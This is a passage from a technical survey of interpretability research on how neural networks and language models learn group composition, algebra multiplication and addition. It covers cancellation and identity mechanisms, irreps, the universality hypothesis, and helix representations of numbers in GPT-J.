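| quasigroup | no | yes | at most 50% |
| magma (any table) | no | not necessarily | near zero |

The network does not appear to use irreps. Besides copying products it has already seen, it relies mainly on two methods:

- **Cancellation.** The network rules out answers that have already appeared in the same row or column. If a sequence shows the other five products in the row of (12) in S3, for example, the only possible answer for (12)(13) is (132). This also works for quasigroups. When cancellation left only one answer, accuracy on quasigroups reached 100% after about 50 examples.
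- **The identity.** One attention head, a part of the transformer that moves information between positions, raises the scores of both symbols in the question. Another lowers the score of the symbol that earlier products reveal to be the identity, which leaves the other symbol as the answer.

Todd and colleagues tested the identity mechanism on 5,000 questions that did not involve the identity. Changing the activations along one direction made the network answer with one of the two symbols in the question 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false product that made the left-hand symbol look like the identity, the network answered with the right-hand symbol 96.1% of the time. These interventions are much stronger evidence for the mechanism than a probe would be, because they change the network's answer in the predicted way.

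The network was weaker at associativity, correctly answering 60% of questions designed to be solvable by associativity with 50 examples and 40% with 200. This makes its success on semigroups surprising. One possible reason is that answers can repeat within a row of a semigroup table, which may make them easier to guess. In non-commutative groups, the attention head that copies answers often favoured the answer to yx when the question was xy. The whole network was still right at least 98% of the time on questions where yx had appeared but xy had not, given 50 or more examples, so other parts of it probably correct this head's errors.

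These results show that a network can apply a method to a new group without changing its weights. But the network needs many products from the new group, so the task resembles filling in held-out pairs. The unseen groups were also the same size as the training groups C_8 and D_4, so the test does not show that the method works for larger groups.

### Multiplication outside groups

Late generalisation can also occur with operations that do not form a group. The transformers that Power and colleagues trained learned a mixed rule modulo 97 that divides x by y if y is odd and subtracts y from x if y is even.

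*Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2026) studied multiplication in algebras. An algebra's elements are lists of numbers that one can add, and its multiplication distributes over addition. Most of the experiments used pairs of numbers modulo 7, which gives 49 elements and a multiplication table of 2,401 cells. Eight numbers modulo 7 determine the whole table, so there are 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, possible rules. As in the group task, the network received only arbitrary labels for the elements.

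One rule was multiplication of complex numbers modulo 7, which the network learned with a clear delay. These numbers form a finite field, meaning that one can divide by any of them except zero. The non-zero elements of any finite field form a cyclic group under multiplication, so apart from the row and column for zero, this table has the same structure as clock addition with 48 numbers. Networks also grokked multiplication of 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3, where many non-zero elements have no inverse.

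Notsawo and colleagues then compared rules that differ in associativity, commutativity and whether they have an identity, sampling ten of each available kind. Associative rules that they classified as having no identity were the easiest to learn, especially if they were also commutative. They suggest that such rules allow more matrix representations, which gives training more solutions to find.

Repetition may explain part of this result. Only 96 of the rules are associative but not commutative, and they all have the form xy = f(x)y or xy = f(y)x, where f maps each element to a number modulo 7. Their tables have only seven different rows or seven different columns, so each cell has six exact copies. As with repetitive words in groups, a network can often fill in a held-out cell by matching it to a copy seen in training. The networks also took longer to generalise when the products spanned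 more dimensions, which fits this explanation.

Notsawo and colleagues also seem to have misclassified some rules by whether they have an identity. To build a rule with an identity, we can choose any of the 48 non-zero elements as the identity, then any of 49 values for the square of one further basis element. This gives 2,352 rules, all associative and commutative, but they count 996. Most of the 1,741 associative and commutative rules that they list as having no identity must therefore have one. Their conclusion that an identity makes learning harder needs rechecking.

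### The same multiplication in new coordinates

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *From Symmetry to Invariance*, varied the description of the elements, which all these algebra experiments had kept fixed. They wrote each element of the eight-element finite field as three bits, its coordinates in a chosen basis. There are 168 ordered bases, but they give only 56 different multiplication tables for the bits. Squaring every element preserves sums and products, so squaring each member of a basis gives a new basis with the same table. Squaring three times in total returns the original basis, and the three bases in such a cycle form a Galois orbit.

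Zhang and Zhang trained small transformers on two bases from each orbit and tested them on the third:

| Task | Accuracy on the third basis | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| multiply, given the orbit's label | 100% | 34% |
| multiply, given the basis | 34% | 34% |
| name the orbit of a basis | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| decide whether two bases share an orbit | 87% | 50% |
| square every member of a basis | 99.6% | not given |

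The 100% in the first row does not show generalisation. The three bases share a table and a label, so every test question had already appeared in training with the same answer. When the network received the basis instead of the label, it did no better than always choosing the most common answer for the two sets of bits.

Squaring a basis is much easier than naming its orbit. The same rule applies to each member separately, and the field has only seven non-zero elements, so a seven-entry lookup table is enough. Orbit labels, however, are arbitrary, and two labelled examples from an orbit do not show how to recognise the third.

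Zhang and Zhang used the squaring network to transfer multiplication to the new bases. They applied it twice to a basis to obtain the other two bases in its orbit. A fixed program then labelled the orbit with whichever of the three came first in a set order. With these labels, a second network multiplied correctly 99.7% of the time. The networks learned squaring and multiplication, but the researchers supplied the procedure that connected them. The method was less reliable for the field of 16 elements, where small errors in squaring more often led to the wrong label or none. The tests covered only familiar tables in new coordinates, since all 56 had appeared in training.

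## Do different networks learn the same thing?

Most of the explanations so far come from close study of one network or one design. Whether they apply more widely depends on the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which the same principles describe every network but each implements them in a partly arbitrary way.

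If universality holds, researchers can learn about the large models people use by carefully studying a small network. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if it fails, researchers should put more effort into automated tools that can interpret those large models directly. Group composition is a good test because mathematicians can list the candidate features, the irreps, before any network is trained.

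### Seven groups, 56 networks

Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four random starting points for each pairing of network and group. One was the usual network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the other was a one-layer transformer with 512. They counted an irrep as learned if the correlation between its character and the logits was above 0.005. A5 is the group of even permutations of five objects.

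| Group | Elements | Non-trivial real irreps | Learned by one-hidden-layer networks | Learned by transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_113 | 113 | 56 | 10–15 | 3–4 |
| C_118 | 118 | 59 | 11–12 | 3–5 |
| D_59 | 118 | 30 | 9–12 | 3–5 |
| D_61 | 122 | 31 | 11–15 | 3–9 |
| S5 | 120 | 6 | 2–4 | 2 |
| S6 | 720 | 10 | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| A5 | 60 | 4 | 3–4 | 1–3 |

All the networks learned features from the same family. In every one-hidden-layer network, the learned irreps accounted for at least 98.5% of the embeddings, far more than chance would produce. Even the 15 frequencies in the C_113 network that learned the most span only 30 of the 113 dimensions, so random weights would have about 27% of their squared size in those dimensions.

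The networks varied a lot in which members of this family they learned. No frequency appeared in all four one-hidden-layer networks for C_113. The four transformers for that group used 13 different frequencies between them, and only one of these appeared in two networks. Transformers learned fewer irreps than the smaller networks, although they have more parameters.

The order in which networks learned the irreps also varied. All eight S5 networks learned the sign irrep first, but two S6 networks never learned it. Two A5 networks learned the five-dimensional irrep before the four-dimensional one.

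Chughtai and colleagues also trained the one-hidden-layer network on S5 from 50 starting points. The networks most often learned two irreps, usually the sign and the standard, but some learned more. None learned the six-dimensional irrep.

They conclude that their results are evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Their main S5 network used only two of the six non-trivial irreps, so studying it alone would have missed the other four. They suggest that researchers check many networks before generalising, and perhaps compile a "periodic table" of the features that can occur. The survey is better evidence for shared features than for a shared algorithm, because later researchers dispute the matrix multiplication that they attributed to all these networks.

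### When a different frequency is only a different name

Some of this variation was bound to occur. In C_113, if a + b = c, then ka + kb = kc for any k. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero k therefore renames the elements without changing the addition table, but it can change the frequencies. For example, a suitable k turns a wave of frequency 16 into one of frequency 43.

The network receives only arbitrary labels, so the task doesn't favour any of the 56 frequencies. Which ones a network uses must therefore depend on its random starting weights and the random choice of training pairs. Two networks that each used a single frequency would differ only in their labels. But relabelling can't explain all the variation, because it never changes how many frequencies a network uses.

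S5 is different because every relabelling of its elements that preserves the multiplication table amounts to renaming the five objects being permuted, which leaves all the characters unchanged. So if two S5 networks use different irreps, no such relabelling can remove that difference.

### Why is the standard irrep so common?

The standard irrep of S5 and its product with the sign irrep are both four-dimensional and faithful. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn either one arbitrarily, but the 50 networks learned the standard irrep much more often. All 20 ordinary networks in Jeong and colleagues' experiments did the same.

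This is odd because the sign-twisted partner looks like the better choice. If the logits are characters, the right answer scores 4 with either irrep. The highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2 with the standard irrep but only 1 with its partner, so the partner gives a wider margin.

Wu and colleagues found a possible answer in the ρ-set circuit, which needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in a set that the irrep permutes. The standard irrep permutes five vectors, one for each object. In the partner irrep, odd permutations also reverse the vectors, so (12) sends the vector for object 1 to minus the vector for object 2. The set must then include the five negatives as well, and no smaller set works. A full circuit therefore takes 5² = 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 10² = 100 for its partner. (S3 has no such puzzle, because multiplying its standard irrep by the sign gives the same irrep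 in rotated coordinates.)

| Irrep of S5 | Vectors in smallest ρ-set | Neurons in full circuit | Frequency in 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 2 | 2 (special circuit) | among the most common |
| standard | 5 | 25 | among the most common |
| second 5-dimensional | 6 | 36 | less common |
| standard × sign | 10 | 100 | less common |
| first 5-dimensional | 10 | 100 | less common |
| 6-dimensional | 20 | 400 | never |

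Wu and colleagues list 12 vectors for the first five-dimensional irrep, but their own table of the ways S5 can permute a set implies that there should be ten, one for each pair of objects.

They state that the irreps' frequencies follow the order of these set sizes. The two ends of the table match this order well, and a full six-dimensional circuit would not fit into 128 neurons. The middle matches less well, because Chughtai and colleagues describe the three less common irreps as about equally frequent, although one needs 36 neurons and the others need 100.

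Stander and colleagues' results provide an independent check on whether different networks learn the standard irrep. All 128 of their S5 networks had some neurons for the subgroups that leave one object in place, and these neurons use the standard irrep. When a network relied mainly on one kind of subgroup, it was generally this kind.

Whether a shortage of neurons causes the preference is less clear. Two of the four S5 transformers, which have 512 neurons, learned the partner instead of the standard irrep. We would expect this if a shortage were the cause, but four networks is a very small sample. Chughtai and colleagues varied the width of the one-hidden-layer network from 32 to 256 neurons and noticed no effect on which irreps it learned.

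Networks can also learn an irrep without a full circuit. One of the four one-hidden-layer S5 networks in the survey learned the sign, the standard irrep, its partner and a five-dimensional irrep. Full circuits for these would take at least 163 neurons, but the network had only 128. It still generalised, but its loss was 7 to 14 times that of the other three.

The results for A5 are a more serious problem. Each of its two three-dimensional irreps permutes the 12 corners of an icosahedron, so a full circuit for either one needs 144 neurons.

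| Irrep of A5 | Vectors in smallest ρ-set | Networks that learned it, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-dimensional (a) | 12 | 7 |
| 3-dimensional (b) | 12 | 6 |
| 4-dimensional | 5 | 5 |
| 5-dimensional | 6 | 3 |

Here the irreps with the largest sets were the most common, although dimension predicts the order better than set size does. Set size is thus a plausible reason why S5 networks prefer the standard irrep to its partner, but not a general rule. The share of the starting weights that each irrep receives probably matters too.

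### How abstract should "the same" be?

McCracken and colleagues defend a much stronger form of universality, arguing that all their networks for modular addition use one abstract algorithm, the approximate Chinese remainder theorem described earlier. How the networks implement it can vary, just as breadth-first search (a standard way of exploring a network of connections) is the same algorithm whether a program uses a linked list or a queue.

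They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. Their own evidence in that paper comes from cyclic groups, and they rely on Stander and colleagues for permutation groups. They name the groups in between as the main gap, which their later studies of dihedral groups and elementary p-groups partly fill.

This conclusion sounds like the opposite of the one Chughtai and colleagues reached, but much of the disagreement is about the level of description:

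| What has to match | Do trained networks match? |
|---|---|
| neurons respond to cosets or approximate cosets | almost always, for modular addition and S5 |
| each neuron mainly uses one irrep | almost always |
| the network follows the full ρ-set formula | 55 of 100 S5 networks |
| the same set of irreps | often for S5, not for C_113 |
| the same weights | no |

A looser description covers more networks but predicts less about each. At the extreme, all networks that get every product right count as "the same", but this predicts nothing else about them. Describing networks by approximate cosets comes fairly close to this extreme for a prime modulus, because every wave is positive on an approximate coset.

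Someone who has studied one network trained on S5 can predict that the next will have sign neurons and will probably use the standard irrep, but not whether it will add a five-dimensional irrep or follow the ρ-set formula closely enough for a proof.

McCracken and colleagues' logarithmic rule gives a testable prediction that a network for C_113 should learn about five frequencies. In the survey, the transformers learned three or four and the one-hidden-layer networks learned 10 to 15, although both designs have trainable embeddings. The rule gives the right order of magnitude but doesn't explain why one design learns about three times as many frequencies as the other.

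### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for circles in three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

They first ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to its activations after the first layer. Waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers stood out. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and a straight line, and modelled the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix times the list

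a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

This list has nine entries. With a single period, it would describe a helix (a circle stretched along a line), so they call the structure a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, a′ + b. They replaced the activation for a′ with the fitted helix for a and measured how much the logit for a + b rose. For comparison, they inserted only the nine main directions of variation in the actual activation for a, the circles without the line, or a fitted polynomial. Each entry in the table is the largest rise at any layer, as a percentage of the largest rise from inserting the actual activation.

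| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the actual activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no meaningful effect, and deleting the helix did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses circular features to add. For division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, the helix did worse than the nine main directions, so the model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

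Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. At some layers, the nine-entry helix for a + b matched the activations at the last position better than the activations' own 27 main directions did.

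The evidence for circles is stronger than the evidence for the clock algorithm. Any method that computes a + b and stores the result on circles would leave a helix for a + b, just as any network that computes ab can contain ρ(ab), however it does so. The pizza algorithm also ends with a wave in a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark also mention a rival explanation, in which particular neurons apply a collection of heuristics instead of one algorithm.

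The language models also use different frequencies from the small networks. A C_113 network's frequencies are arbitrary, whereas the language models' periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 suit the decimal notation of numbers in ordinary text. Because this notation favours some periods over others, different language models might agree on their periods more closely than small networks agree on their frequencies.

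The task also isn't quite group composition. All four circles return to their starting point after 100 numbers, so on their own they only give the sum modulo 100. 37 and 137 are at the same point on every circle, so the models have to get the hundreds digit from the straight line or from something else.

### Permutations in language models

Li and colleagues studied composition in S3 and S5 with transformer language models, some already trained on text. These models compose a long sequence in pairs, and some find the sign of the product separately in their early layers.

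Models with the same design, trained on the same task, can learn either of these two methods, depending on the run. The method can affect accuracy on long sequences, and the version with a separate sign seems harder for models to implement reliably. Li and colleagues could steer which method a model learned by first training it on a related task that encouraged or discouraged the use of parity.

They could tell the methods apart by copying activations between two sequences with different first elements. If the two first elements had the same parity, both methods gave the pattern expected from composing in pairs. If the parities differed, copying only the beginning of the other sequence no longer produced that sequence's full answer in models that track parity separately, because their early layers had already passed the wrong parity to the last position.

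There are clear similarities to the small S5 networks. All eight in the survey learned the sign first, and for both kinds of model the sign is an easy partial answer that rules out half the candidates. The models also learned methods from a small family, and which ones they learned depended partly on chance, as weak universality predicts.

The resemblance is known only for the order of the steps. The experiments by Li and colleagues show which elements a layer has combined, but not how it combines two of them, so they don't reveal whether the models use irreps or cosets. In one model, a linear classifier could not predict the parity of the product from the activations. Storing permutations only through the standard irrep could explain this, because parity is uncorrelated with all of that irrep's matrix entries, but many other encodings could explain it too.

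All of these models were trained on permutation sequences. Li and colleagues suggest that language models might reuse such a mechanism to track changing situations in stories, code or games, but they did not test this.
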